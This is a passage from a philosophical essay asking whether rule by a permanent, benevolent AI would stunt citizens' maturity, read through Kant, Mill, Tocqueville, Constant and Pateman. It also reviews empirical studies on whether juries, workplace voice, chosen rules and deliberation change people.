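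*Kant on Enlightenment* repeats a story Kant told about this kind of reliance. A servant screamed to a scholar that one of the rooms was on fire, and the scholar replied that such things were his wife's concern. Kant also thought that some people hand over their judgement out of cunning, so that they can blame someone else when they have acted wrongly. An official who signs whatever the AI drafts, and blames the AI when something goes wrong, is doing the same. Whether or not such people lose their abilities, their dependence is self-incurred, because they could think for themselves and would rather not.

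Reasoned deference is a much harder case for Kant. Suppose a woman spends ten years recording how an AI's advice compares with her own judgement. On her savings, her health and her quarrels with relatives, the AI has done better, and by the widest margin when she was surest it was wrong. She decides to follow it from now on even when she disagrees. She has not been lazy, since keeping the record took work, and accepting the results took some courage. She also used her own understanding to decide this. Hamann makes a similar claim for himself in *Hamann's letter to Kraus*, where he says he will gladly accept Plato's guardianship over his understanding, with a grain of salt, "without incurring any guilt through lack of heart".

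Schulting, in *Maturity, Freedom of Thought and Emancipation*, argues that Kant can allow some of this. People may rely on scientists, pastors or doctors as long as they keep the final authority over what they hold to be true, and the responsibility for it. If they accept an expert's authority without question, they hand over the responsibility too, and so incapacitate themselves. On this view the woman may keep her adviser as long as she goes on questioning it. But she has usually made things worse when she overruled the AI, so she needs some reason to keep the final authority when she would apparently do better never to use it.

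### Deference about facts and about ends

She may not have such a reason when the question is one of fact. Whether a bridge will hold doesn't depend on what she or the AI thinks, and the bridges that have stood or fallen are evidence about whether to trust her judgment or the AI's. She still decides where she wants to go. *Kant on Enlightenment* concedes that Kant's suspicion of paid experts is too drastic, and finds the doctor a worse example than the pastor.

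The mathematician Alexander Gamburd is uneasy about relying on AI even for facts. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) adds "a machine that proves for me" to Kant's list of guardians. He was responding to OpenAI's proof, in September 2026, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a proof-checking program verified it using 616,000 lines of code. As far as was publicly known when Gamburd wrote, no human had read all 166 pages. Mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not checked, which he compares to holding a promissory note, because anyone with the training could read the proof. He expects AI to soon produce proofs that no human could follow in a lifetime, and accepting one of those would be more like accepting an article of faith.

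Gamburd is right that something would be missing if mathematicians knew that a theorem was true without knowing why, but his comparison with faith is less convincing. A proof checker applies rules that people wrote and can inspect, and it applies them the same way whoever submits the proof, so trusting its verdict is quite unlike trusting a priest. An engineer who needs to know only whether the theorem holds can rely on it without loss. But no program can certify most of what a ruler has to know, such as what a pension reform will do. People would have to judge the AI's forecasts by its record, which is weaker evidence when nobody has tried anything like the plan before.

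Suppose the AI tells a country to spend less on care for the old and more on children. Part of its case rests on facts, such as how many years of life each policy would save. The rest depends on how much those years matter compared with what the country owes people who paid taxes all their lives. A good record with bridges and pensions does not show that the AI is right about this moral question. Even someone who thinks that there are moral facts, and that the AI knows them better than we do, needs evidence that it does, and that evidence would probably have to come from moral judgements people already trust.

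Kant has a further reason to resist deference about ends. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a paper on how policymakers should respond to AI, starts from his definition of enlightenment and connects it with his basic moral rule, to act only on a principle that you could will as a universal law. An adviser can help you find such a principle but cannot will it for you. The pastor who has a conscience for you is therefore a much stronger example of immaturity than the doctor who chooses your diet.

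Yet people do sometimes defer about ends, and sensibly. A man who knows that he is unfair when he is angry may ask his sister whether to send a letter, and take her word for it before he can see why. He trusts her because he has often agreed with her after calming down. So an adviser can build a record on ends as well, based on the man's own later agreement, and an AI could earn trust in the same way. But the record continues only while he keeps judging for himself afterwards. If he stopped, he could no longer tell whether her advice was still good or whether he had simply got used to taking it. This is the reason that Schulting's condition needed. The woman with the ten-year record can let the AI overrule her about facts, but she has to keep judging ends for herself, because her judgement is her evidence that the AI deserves to be followed.

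Political decisions do not divide neatly into ends that people can choose and means they can leave to the AI. A town may want both quiet and cheap flights, and find out how much of one it would give up for the other only when it has to decide about a runway. Whoever decides about the runway also decides that trade-off. If the AI in the test case disagreed with the residents about how much quiet is worth, its view would prevail, so its rule involves much more than deference about facts.

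A resident could still avoid immaturity in Kant's sense. She could study the decision about the runway, conclude that the AI had undervalued quiet, publish her reasons and obey. She would be using her own understanding, without direction from another, on a question about ends. Kant gives no reason to think people would find this hard to keep up for a lifetime, but Mill thought few would take the trouble to think if their thinking would have no effect.

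## Why did Mill think a perfect despot would stunt the people?

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill rejected the view, common in his day, that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He called this a "radical and most pernicious misconception". He granted his opponents nearly everything they could ask for, instead of objecting that good despots are rare and often have bad heirs. Their despot passes good laws and repeals bad ones, taxes people lightly and fairly, puts the best candidate in every post, and runs the courts as well as the state of the country allows.

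Mill acknowledged that he was assuming a lot. Such a ruler would need correct and detailed information about every branch of government in every district, and would have only twenty-four hours a day. Mill thought a good man would be unlikely to accept such a demanding job, except to escape something intolerable and prepare the way for something better. This was a serious objection to any human king, but a system that can run thousands of copies of itself at once would not be short of attention, so the all-seeing ruler Mill assumed for the sake of argument no longer seems far-fetched.

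Mill separated this argument from another in the same chapter, that even well-meaning rulers overlook people who have no share in power. Members of Parliament sincerely wanted to help the working classes, Mill wrote, but hardly any of them ever looked at a question, such as the right to strike, with a working man's eyes. The test case removes that problem by assuming that the AI decides well, but it leaves open Mill's argument about character, where he thought popular government had its clearest advantage. He asked what sort of human beings people would become if one ruler of "superhuman mental activity" managed everything for "a mentally passive people", and answered by considering their intellectual, practical and moral abilities.

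### Thinking that has no effect

Under a despot, people may speculate about pure theory and suggest practical measures, but only someone with an established reputation can hope that the ruler will hear of their suggestions. Mill thought most people would not study a question if their conclusions could make no difference. Doing so takes "a very unusual taste for intellectual exercise in and for itself", which only a few people in each generation have.

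Mill thought some intelligence would survive under a perfect despot. People would still need it, within a narrow range, to run a farm or a household, some would study science, and officials would learn the maxims of administration. But he thought the general public would lose interest in larger questions, or know about them only the way people who have never handled a tool know about carpentry.

Two years earlier, in his essay On Liberty, Mill had set out his general view of how abilities grow. He held that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use, and that people use them by making choices. Following a custom merely because it is the custom takes only the ability to imitate, while someone who plans his own life has to observe, predict, gather what he needs to decide, make the decision, and stick to it. Mill admitted that other people might steer a person along a good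 path without any of this, but he asked what that person would be worth as a human being.

By this part of Mill's view, the people in the test case exercise their abilities all the time, because they observe, predict and decide when they choose their careers, partners and religions. He even wrote in the same essay that despotism does not have its worst effects as long as individuality survives under it. To show that the AI stunts its subjects, he would have to show that private choices leave some important ability unused.

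The AI would also be a much better listener than Mill's despot. Suppose a nurse notices that the rules for discharging patients send frail people home on Fridays, when nobody can visit them until Monday. If she wrote to a health ministry, it might take years to act on her letter, or never read it. The AI could read it at once, judge it on its merits and change the rule that afternoon. Her thinking would then have more effect than it would in most democracies, so by Mill's own argument she would have a reason to keep thinking.

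But this works only while she knows something that the AI doesn't. As its records improved, it would notice the Friday problem before she did, and it would already have considered most of the arguments in any letter about taxes. It would still need people to tell it things, but mainly about themselves, such as whether a new clinic frightens them or how much they would give up for a quieter street. They would influence the government as patients influence a doctor, by saying where it hurts. People who had thought hard about what they wanted would give the AI better information, but few of them would need to understand a budget to do it. So Mill's premise becomes more plausible as the ruler gets better, although one would expect an objection to despots to become weaker.

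Mill goes too far in claiming that only a few minds in a generation will think hard without expecting to put the results to practical use. Football supporters spend years studying tactics and transfers although they will never pick the team, and plenty of people read about the fall of Rome. Curiosity and the pleasure of arguing seem to motivate far more people than Mill allows.

Mill makes a better point later in the chapter, where he says that the test of real thinking is "successful application to practice". A football supporter who is sure that the manager should have played two strikers never sees his theory tested, whereas a manager who holds the same theory can try it in the next match. People under the AI could check some of their opinions. If they predicted that a housing law would raise rents, for example, they could watch the rents. But they would only be checking the AI's plan.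 Nobody would ever try their own plans, so they could believe for a lifetime that those plans would have worked.

### Caring without acting

Mill thought that people's moral abilities would shrink too. "The food of feeling is action," he writes, and even family affection depends on people doing things for each other. Someone who has nothing to do for his country will stop caring about it. An old saying held that a despotism contains at most one patriot, the despot. People who leave everything to the government treat its failures as they treat bad weather. Mill did not expect religion to make up for this, because under a despot it tends to become a private matter of each believer's own salvation.

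People in the test case could still teach their country's children, nurse its sick and crew its lifeboats, and there is no obvious reason why they would stop caring about it. But they could not take responsibility for what it does as a country, such as whether it admits refugees or goes to war. A lifeboat volunteer might love the coast and the people on it, yet see foreign policy as something she neither controls nor is responsible for.

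Mill then contrasted the active type of character, which "struggles against evils", with the passive type, which endures them. Moralists tend to praise the passive type, and most of us like our neighbours to be passive because it makes them less trouble. Mill preferred the active type because discontented people are the ones who improve things, and because an energetic person can learn patience more easily than a patient one can learn energy. He denied that passive people are usually contented. Many want what others have, do not believe they could get it by their own efforts, and become envious.

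Mill's evidence that government shapes character is poor. He reports that when something goes wrong the French recommend patience and the English say "What a shame!", and he calls "Orientals" the most envious people in the world. Even if these descriptions were fair, they wouldn't show how government affects character, because the peoples also differed in wealth, religion and much else.

Mill argued that a despot can discourage initiative without punishing it: "Endeavour is even more effectually restrained by the certainty of its impotence". He also thought that good despots could be worse for initiative than bad ones. A bad despot who has what he wants may leave people alone, but a good one insists on improving how they do their own business. Mill's example was Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, whose regulations told French manufacturers which processes to use.

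Unlike Colbert, the AI in the test case leaves people to run their private lives. A woman could found a company, fail, and found another, and nobody would call her passive. The only decisions she would be certain she couldn't influence are the ones the AI makes. Mill has to assume either that helplessness in politics spreads into the rest of life, or that energy in the rest of life is not enough to keep people from being stunted.

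### Juries and town meetings

Mill thought government could teach people as well as stunt them. He credited the assembly and popular courts of ancient Athens with raising the average citizen's intellect far above that of any other large population, ancient or modern. He thought Englishmen of the lower middle class got a smaller benefit of the same kind from sitting on juries and holding parish offices, which made them "very different beings" from men who had only ever copied documents or served in shops.

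Mill cared most about the moral part of the lesson. A shopkeeper on a jury has to weigh interests that are not his own, set aside his likes and dislikes, and apply rules that exist for the common good. He usually works with people who have more practice at this and who give him reasons. In time he comes to feel that he is one of the public, and that what benefits the public benefits him.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who visited the United States in 1831, had already described such a school in much more detail. His *Democracy in America*, whose first volume appeared in 1835, explained how New England townships worked. A township had two or three thousand people. If it needed a school, the selectmen, whom the voters elected each year, called everyone to a meeting and explained the need, the likely cost and the best site. The townspeople then decided whether to build, chose the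 site, voted the tax and told the selectmen to carry out the decision. Any ten citizens could demand a meeting on a proposal of their own. There were nineteen principal offices, and anyone who refused to serve could be fined. Most of the offices were paid so that poorer people could serve.

"Town-meetings are to liberty what primary schools are to science," Tocqueville wrote. He also saw that able governments dislike them because townships make many mistakes, and a highly civilised state loses patience before the experiment is over. This problem would be extreme for a benevolent AI, which would know that the town was about to put its school in the wrong place and how many children would have a longer walk. But if it corrected the site, the meeting would have decided nothing. Tocqueville thought that a town without power of its own could have good subjects but no active citizens.

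Neither Mill nor Tocqueville compared people who served with similar people who did not, so abler and more public-spirited people may have taken more of the offices. Researchers have since tried to separate this explanation from the possibility that serving taught people these qualities. Even without those results, Mill and Tocqueville give a believable account of how the learning would happen, which Mill's remarks about national character lack.

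### A despot who allows free speech

The ruler in Mill's opening argument allows hardly any political life. But Mill then imagines a despot who behaves almost exactly like the AI in the test case. This ruler allows a free press and open discussion, lets towns manage local business, and may even consult elected councils, while keeping the final power over taxes and laws. Mill concedes that this would remove "a considerable part of the evils characteristic of despotism". People would become capable of handling public affairs, and their opinions would no longer simply echo the government's.

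That is a large concession, since it means that free speech and local self-government would prevent much of the stunting Mill had just described. But he thought the arrangement could not last. Sooner or later the majority would oppose something the ruler wanted to do. If he gave way, he would no longer be a despot but a constitutional king whom nobody could remove. If he did not, he would have to crush the opposition or live in permanent conflict with his people, which Mill thought he was bound to lose.

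A human king loses such a conflict because he depends on his subjects to collect taxes and fight for him, and eventually too few are willing. An AI with machines to do this work could hold out, and the test case assumes that its subjects cannot remove it. They could therefore oppose it freely for decades without ever winning on the questions where they disagree with it most, which Mill thought impossible. If he was right that people are discouraged by the certainty that they are powerless, most would eventually give up, and only a few stubborn people would stay involved in politics. But if the AI usually did what the majority wanted, many might never feel powerless enough to be discouraged.

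Mill also grants that a despot may educate his people, and that doing it properly would be the best excuse for his rule. But he argues that any education that aims to make them more than machines will lead them to demand control of their own actions. His example is the leaders of the French Enlightenment, who went to Jesuit schools and still gained an appetite for freedom there.

So the AI seems to have a choice between schooling people badly, which stunts them, and schooling them well, which makes them want to govern. This is a problem for a ruler who wants to stay in power without a struggle, but it does less to show that the people would stay children. If people educated in the AI's schools formed their own views about government and demanded a say in it, they would already have much of the maturity that Mill thought a despot would deny them. If the AI refused them a share in government,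 it would be treating adults as children, which is a different complaint from having kept them childish.

Educated people might also make no such demand. In the chosen version of the test case, competent adults debated AI rule for years and then voted for it. Suppose their great-grandchildren go to excellent schools, read Locke, Kant and Mill, argue about them, and are still content. Mill would have to say that the schools had failed. If his only evidence were that the pupils are content, nothing could count against his view. He would need an independent sign of failure, such as the pupils being unable to find the weak point in one of the AI's plans, or to organise a town's water supply when the AI asked them to try.

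Tocqueville would have regarded their contentment as a symptom. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he predicted a new kind of oppression in democratic countries, so mild that "despotism" and "tyranny" seemed to him the wrong words. He imagined an immense power that looks after people's safety, needs and pleasures. It would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared them for adulthood, but it tries "to keep them in perpetual childhood". People can even elect this power, and he wrote that they then console themselves for being in tutelage with the thought that "they have chosen their own guardians". The voters in the chosen version could say the same, although they can never choose again.

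The power he feared also directs people's industry and divides up their inheritances, and so relieves them of "all the trouble of living". In the test case, people keep most of that trouble, since they still have to decide whether to leave a dull job or a bad marriage.

Mill would have objected to such a ruler even if its tone was parental and its intentions were good. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he had already described and rejected the idea that the rich should act as parents to the poor, with "affectionate tutelage on the one side, respectful and grateful deference on the other".

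Mill allowed one exception. In an extreme emergency, a free people could give someone absolute power for a strictly limited time, as some ancient Greek cities did. He excused this only if the dictator, like Solon of Athens or Pittacus of Mytilene, used all of that power to remove whatever was keeping the nation from freedom. He similarly accepted government by leading-strings, the toddlers' reins that Kant had also written about, only "as a means of gradually training the people to walk alone". He also used this kind of reasoning to defend despotic rule over colonised peoples. An AI that took charge during a catastrophic epidemic, rebuilt the courts and parliament, and then gave up its powers might meet Mill's conditions, but the ruler in the test case cannot, because its rule is permanent.

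### A ruler with no successor

Mill claims that, in a reasonably advanced country, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one because it is "far more relaxing and enervating". He argues that the emperor Augustus's long, mild rule broke the Romans' spirit, leaving them without the will to rebel against his much harsher successor, Tiberius. The civil wars before Augustus could also explain their obedience, because the fighting had killed many of the people most likely to resist and left others ready to accept almost any peace.

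Even if Mill was right about Rome, his example requires the mild ruler to die and leave a weakened people to someone worse, in this case Tiberius. An AI that never dies and never goes wrong has no successor. Mill also predicted that a people under a good despot will decline until a stronger despot or a more energetic neighbour conquers them, but the AI would handle their defence, presumably better than they could. He warned too that things "left to take care of themselves inevitably decay", but in the test case the AI is taking care of them.

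In each of these predictions, people's weakness harms them only after their guardian fails. The predictions are good reasons to worry about an actual AI, whose values might change after everyone had forgotten how to run a country. But if the guardian cannot fail, Mill has to say that the weakness is bad even though nothing bad follows from it.

Mill argues that reformers who long for a strong ruler to force good laws on a stubborn public forget the main element of good government, "the improvement of the people themselves". He thinks we should judge a government by what it makes of its citizens as well as by how well it manages their business. He puts their improvement first because their well-being is the whole purpose of government and because their good qualities "supply the moving force which works the machinery". For example, courts fail if witnesses lie, and elections fail if voters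 sell their votes.

The AI would remove most of the second reason, because it can draft laws, check evidence and run hospitals without depending much on how wise or public-spirited its subjects are. Only the first reason remains, and it supports Mill only if intelligence, energy and concern for others are themselves part of people's well-being, or are worth having even if they make no one better off.

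Mill would probably not have been troubled by losing the practical reason. In *On Liberty*, he imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thought that exchanging even the half-developed people of his own time for these machines would be a considerable loss, because improving people is the most important work that people do. His example is close to a machine that governs, but his machines would replace people, whereas the AI would take over only one of their jobs. Someone could agree that a world of machines would be much worse than a world of people, and still not mind if people never learned to write a government budget.

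Mill, in *The subjection of women* (1869), gave a further reason for preferring self-government. He was confident that no citizen of a free country would give up freedom for "good and skilful administration", because knowing that they were working out their own destiny, and were responsible for it, would make up for a good deal of clumsy government. This reason doesn't depend on self-government teaching people anything, so it would apply even to people whose abilities were already fully developed. But the voters in the chosen version accepted the exchange Mill thought nobody would consider.

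### Growing up outside politics

An obvious objection is that people can mature in many other ways. They learn judgement from difficult work, patience from raising children, and fairness from running a club whose members dislike each other. Most citizens of democracies also hardly take part in government. If they are mature anyway, their maturity must have come from something else.

In *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, a lecture given in Paris in 1819, the Swiss-born French politician and writer Benjamin Constant explained why modern citizens take so little part in government. He argued that for the ancient Greeks and Romans, liberty meant sharing directly in power by debating war and peace in the public square, voting on laws and judging officials. In return, they accepted control over nearly everything they did in private. At Sparta, a musician could not add a string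 to his lyre without offending the magistrates. Modern people want to speak, trade, worship and amuse themselves as they like. *Two Hundred Years of the Liberty of the Moderns* (Levy, 2019) stresses that this is a liberty for diverse people with different lives to lead.

Constant thought modern people took less part in politics than the ancients because of their circumstances, not because they were lazier. Modern states were far larger, commerce kept citizens busy, and they had no slaves to do the work while they talked politics. An Athenian could see that his vote mattered, while a modern citizen is "lost in the multitude" and can hardly ever perceive his own influence.

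If people don't think hard when their thinking has no effect, then a voter with one vote among thirty million has little more reason to study the budget than a subject of the AI has, which is awkward for Mill. Tocqueville accepted that conclusion. He wrote that people who depend on the state for everything else will gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves, even if they elect its leaders every few years. He also thought that freedom mattered less in great affairs than in small ones, provided that people could be sure of keeping the small freedoms without the great ones. He doubted that they could, but the test case assumes that they can. By his standard, people who managed their own daily lives under the AI might be less childish than voters whose elected government managed everything for them.

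However, Tocqueville's small matters included the village school and the road to it, and in the test case the AI makes the final decisions about the public budget that covers them. It could hand these matters over to ordinary people without much loss to anyone. If it did, and didn't interfere with the results, they might get more practice in public business than they do in a country where professional politicians and officials handle nearly all of it.

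Mill thought citizens would learn from taking their turn in public duties, and he never claimed that voting alone would educate them. He believed the rest of life was too narrow to teach the same things. Most men's work was routine, done to satisfy daily wants, and neither the work nor its product led them to think about anything beyond particular individuals. Without common business, he thought, a neighbour is only a rival, and the most a lawgiver could hope for would be "a flock of sheep innocently nibbling the grass side by side".

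That may have been fair to a clerk in 1861 who copied letters all day, but it is much less fair to a nurse who has one hour for four patients who each need half an hour, or to a teacher deciding how much class time to give one disruptive boy. They weigh other people's interests every day and see what happens when they get it wrong. Mill had said in *On Liberty* that voluntary associations, including industrial and charitable ones, train people as juries and local councils do, by getting them used to managing things together. The people in the test case have as many of these associations as they want.

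Members of a club who disagree can split up more easily than people in a town can, and this matters for Mill's argument. If half of a choir wants to sing only Bach, the other half can start another choir, but townspeople who oppose a rubbish dump by the river still have to live with the smell if it is built there. People who govern a town therefore have to deal with neighbours they would never have chosen and justify decisions to the people who lose by them. Much of what Mill hoped a juror would learn comes from this.

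Private life contains some of it too. Twenty families who own flats under one leaking roof cannot easily walk away from each other, and they must agree on whether the family on the ground floor should pay as much as the one whose ceiling is dripping. They may learn as much about fairness from the roof as a parish officer learned from the drains. But they argue within rules about property and debt that somebody else has settled. They don't have to ask whether those rules are fair to people who own no flat, and they cannot change the rules if they do ask. The AI would take these larger questions away from everyone, although in a democracy a few hundred legislators decide them and the rest of the people mostly watch.

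Constant thought that even the watching was worth a great deal. After explaining why modern people care so much about private life, he ended his lecture by warning them not to give up political power for it. Their rulers, he said, would gladly spare them the trouble and tell them, "leave this happiness to us and we shall give it to you". One reason for his warning was security. He compared a man who ignores politics because he enjoys his private life to someone on the first floor who does not care that the house stands on sand. The test case assumes that security, so this reason does not apply to it. His other reason was that people have a calling to develop themselves as well as to be happy, and he described political liberty as the "most effective means of self-development that heaven has given us".

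He compared people too busy to govern to rich men who hire stewards to run their estates. Sensible owners stay well informed so that they can tell whether the steward is careless or dishonest. A nation should watch its representatives in the same way and dismiss them if they betray its trust. On this view, ordinary citizens who never hold office still get practice, because supervising the government takes some knowledge and judgement.

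The AI's subjects would be like a landowner whose steward has never made a mistake and cannot be dismissed. The landowner could read the accounts, but after a few years he probably wouldn't. Many voters already don't check their government's work, and Constant complained that modern people neglect their political rights. Under AI rule, a town councillor or a tireless campaigner would therefore lose a large part of what has formed them, while a neighbour who has never been to a meeting would lose very little. Mill would have wanted the neighbour at the meeting too, so his argument is as much a criticism of existing democracies as of the despot he imagined.

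## Does taking part in government change people?

Mill thought that serving on a jury made a shopkeeper a better citizen, but he had no way to test this, and for about a century hardly anyone else tried. Carole Pateman's *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) turned his claim into one that social scientists could test. She was arguing against the leading theorists of democracy of her time. Post-war surveys had found that most citizens, especially poorer ones, took little interest in politics, and that many held authoritarian views. The theorists concluded that a democracy needs most people only to choose between competing leaders every few years, and that it might become unstable if apathetic citizens took a larger part.

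Pateman pointed out that political apathy was more common among people of low social status. If some people lacked the character for politics, she argued, they should be about equally common in every class. She thought the more likely cause was low-status jobs, in which people carried out others' decisions all day and got no practice in making any. On her theory, taking part produces the qualities it requires, so that "the more individuals participate the better able they become to do so". Mill had looked mainly to juries and parish offices for this education, but Pateman thought the workplace mattered most because people spend so much of their lives there.

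According to her doctoral thesis, *Participation and Recent Theories of Democracy* (1970), taking part should make people feel competent to do so, lead them to care about matters beyond their private interests, and teach them political skills. Later studies have measured roughly the same things: people's sense of their own power (political efficacy), their public spirit, and their knowledge. Someone can gain one of these without the others. For example, a man may leave his first council meeting convinced that he can change the town without having learned anything about how it is run.

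### The people who turn up are different

If town councillors know more about budgets than their neighbours do, sitting on the council may have taught them, or they may have stood for election because they already found budgets interesting. Jane Mansbridge, an American political scientist, thought it likely that taking part in one forum encourages people to take part in others, but found that "it has been hard to demonstrate this effect persuasively" (quoted in Gastil, Deess and colleagues, *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, 2008). According to The Jury Expert, both she and Pateman doubted that anyone could design a suitable test.

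Their caution looks justified in the case of work. Many studies had found that people with more say in their jobs were also more active in politics, but those studies compared different people at one point in time. Adman (2008), in *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, used a Swedish national survey that followed the same people over time to see whether their political activity changed after their experience at work. He found no effect and concluded that the earlier studies may have overestimated it.

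An average effect of zero can also hide effects that cancel out. *High Involvement Work Systems and Political Efficacy* followed a workplace that introduced a system to involve workers more. Overall, the workers' sense of political power did not change. It rose in one department, where the system had strong support and worked well, and fell in another, where managers gave the system little support and already got on badly with the workers. With only two departments to compare, many things could explain the difference. But people who agree to take part and then find that nobody listens could plausibly end up feeling less powerful than before.

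### What juries do to voters

Juries offer a better test because courts summon people who have not volunteered, and because events outside the jurors' control often end a trial early. Gastil and colleagues compared jurors who deliberated with jurors who heard the case begin but went home when the judge declared a mistrial or the parties settled. The researchers collected records on 13,237 jurors in eight American counties and matched about two-thirds of them to official voting histories, which typically covered about five years before the trial and five years after it.

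Among people who had voted in fewer than half of earlier elections, serving on a criminal jury raised later turnout by about 4 percentage points if the jury reached a verdict and by about 7 points if it deadlocked on at least one charge. The researchers found no significant effect on people who already voted often, or on anyone who served on a civil jury, the kind Tocqueville praised most. The 4-point result met only a lenient standard of statistical significance, which chance alone would meet about one time in ten.

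The pattern gives some support to the idea that deliberating caused the gains. Jurors who had to decide on more charges gained more. Alternates, who sit through the trial but take no part in the decision, showed no significant gain, though the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule one out. The deadlocked juries are also awkward for the theory. *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (Gastil, Deess and Weiser 2002), a smaller study of one county, predicted that jurors would benefit from reaching a verdict, and put deadlocked jurors in the comparison group. In the national study, the deadlocked jurors gained the most. The researchers suggest this is because these juries argued for about nine hours on average, against less than four for juries that agreed. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result.

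Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, re-examined the civil trials to see whether some kinds affected voting even though the average showed no effect. Jurors voted more afterwards if their jury had twelve members, had to be unanimous, or had judged an organisation rather than an individual. These findings need repeating, because dividing a null result into enough subgroups will produce some apparent effect by chance. The result for unanimity is plausible, though, since jurors who must all agree have to answer the last dissenters instead of outvoting them. If people learn fairness from disagreements they cannot walk away from, as the families under the leaking roof might, a unanimous jury should teach more of it.

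Hans and colleagues are cautious about the comparison because nobody knows how often these jurors would have voted if the court had never summoned them. A juror who gives up three days of work and then hears that the parties have settled may think less of public duties than before. Such disappointment could explain part of the gap between the groups.

The more serious limitation is that the studies measured turnout, and people can vote more often without voting more wisely. Turnout is at best a sign of public spirit. Interviews with twelve jurors suggest that it is a reasonable one, since nine brought up voting when discussing their responsibilities or what serving meant to them. There is less evidence about knowledge. Hans and colleagues report that Paula Consolini's 1992 doctoral research found considerable gains in what some jurors knew about the courts, along with more political self-confidence.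 Those gains are worth having, but Mill hoped for better judgement about public affairs in general.

### Twenty minutes a week

*Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority and justice* (Wu and Paluck, 2020) describes an experiment in a Chinese textile factory. Each sewing group there began the day with a 20-minute meeting in which the supervisor lectured the workers on their output and set each one a target. The experiment covered 65 groups, with 1,752 workers. In half the groups, chosen at random, the supervisor instead kept quiet at one meeting a week for six weeks while the workers discussed their problems and methods, and then each worker announced her own target. The other groups kept their usual meetings, with a researcher watching.

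A month after the meetings ended, workers who had done the talking agreed less with statements such as "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn". Their agreement averaged 3.87 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.23 in the other groups. They were also less likely to believe that people generally get what they deserve, and they reported more interest in politics and more say in family decisions. Wu and Paluck ran a similar experiment with 172 administrative staff at an American university and found effects of about the same size on the two attitudes they measured, though the smaller sample made these estimates less precise.

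Wu and Paluck put the changes at about one standard deviation, which is large for a few short meetings. In the factory, this was roughly a third of a point on the scale for authority. The results rely on workers' own reports, and nobody observed whether they spoke up more at home or followed the news. Still, random assignment deals with the problem that undermined earlier research, because the groups that talked had not chosen to.

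The finding fits Kant's view at least as well as Mill's. Kant thought that people stay immature partly because they are afraid to judge without a guardian, and these workers became a little less willing to defer after a little practice in speaking. But they gained very little power, since they set their own targets while the factory's managers still made every decision that bound them as a group. Pateman would hardly have called this democracy, because she objected to using the word for "a friendly approach by supervisors" that leaves authority unchanged. But she granted that fairly minor changes in authority at work might be enough to give people a sense of political power.

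So the experiment is good evidence that having a voice changes people, but it isn't evidence that they need the final say. The people in the test case can have as many meetings of this kind as they like. If an AI ruler wanted its subjects to be less submissive, it could within a week introduce meetings like those Wu and Paluck studied.

### Rules that people choose

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, came closer to testing the effect of having the final say itself. They had 276 students at Brown University play a game on computers in groups of four. In each round, each student was paired with another member of the group, and both chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they got 50 points each, and if both defected, they got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the other student got 10. A student did better by defecting whatever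 the other did, but both did better if they both cooperated than if they both defected. By the tenth round only about 7 per cent still cooperated.

The students then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. With the fine, a student could expect slightly more points from cooperating than from defecting, but only if almost certain that the other student would cooperate too. The computer randomly chose whether to count each group's votes. If it ignored them, it randomly chose whether to impose the fine. The students learned which had happened and played ten more rounds.

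In the next round, 72 per cent of students cooperated in groups that had voted for the fine, and 50 per cent in groups on which the computer had imposed it. This comparison is not yet fair, because groups that chose the fine contained more people who wanted it, and such people may be more cooperative anyway. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared students who had voted the same way:

| How the student voted | Cooperated when the group chose the fine | Cooperated when the computer imposed it |
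|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated much more when the vote had counted, and the difference lasted through the remaining rounds. Opponents at first behaved the same either way. Later they cooperated more for a few rounds, partly because they kept meeting supporters who did, and then the effect disappeared.

The result does not seem to hold everywhere. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, in *The Democracy Effect*, found it again when they reanalyzed the original data with a different statistical method, but not in a new experiment in which students did real work and nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort. One explanation is that choosing a rule together mainly helps where people have to trust each other to follow it. Paying taxes and saving water in a drought depend on this kind of trust, so the effect could matter a good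 deal in politics even if it is absent from solitary work.

The students whose votes the computer ignored got a rule that many of them wanted, but followed it less willingly because they had not chosen it. The AI in the test case could expect some of the same reluctance from people it overruled. It could make up for this with stricter enforcement, though people who cooperate because they fear a fine are not showing the public spirit that Mill had in mind. But the computer chose at random, and students might have followed a rule more readily if it came from a source with an excellent record. The session also lasted little more than half an hour, which is too short to show whether years of choosing rules would change people's characters.

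### A long weekend of politics

In late 2019 the organisers of "America in One Room" brought together more than 500 randomly selected registered voters from across the United States to discuss five major issues for three days. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, compared them with a control group that answered the same questions but did not attend. About a year later the two groups differed in both their voting intentions and their actual votes. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, calls the effects on turnout and voting large, and says that those who changed most had come to follow politics more.

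The three days still had an effect a year later, which is remarkable. But people who agree to spend a long weekend discussing politics may be unusually open to it, so the same event might do less for those who would rather stay at home. Like the sewing workers, the participants also talked without deciding anything. Pateman regards this as the weakness of such events. In *Reflecting on Fifty Years of Democratic Theory* (2019), an interview with the political scientist Graham Smith, she welcomes better discussion but asks how far it can get people if it takes place "in the same old institutional structures".

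Voting does involve a decision, though each voter has only a tiny share in it. Experiments on whether voting makes people better informed have had mixed results. Peter Loewen, Henry Milner and Bruce Hicks studied students in Montreal during Quebec's 2007 election. They paid all of them to complete surveys, but half also had to vote to get the money. Those who had to vote ended up knowing little or no more about politics than the rest. Victoria Shineman paid people to vote in a San Francisco city election and found that they became better informed about it. Perhaps people will look up the candidates for an unfamiliar local office once they have a reason to vote, while a national or provincial campaign reaches them anyway. Mill never claimed that voting alone turns people into competent judges of public policy, and neither experiment supports that idea.

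### Does politics make people worse?

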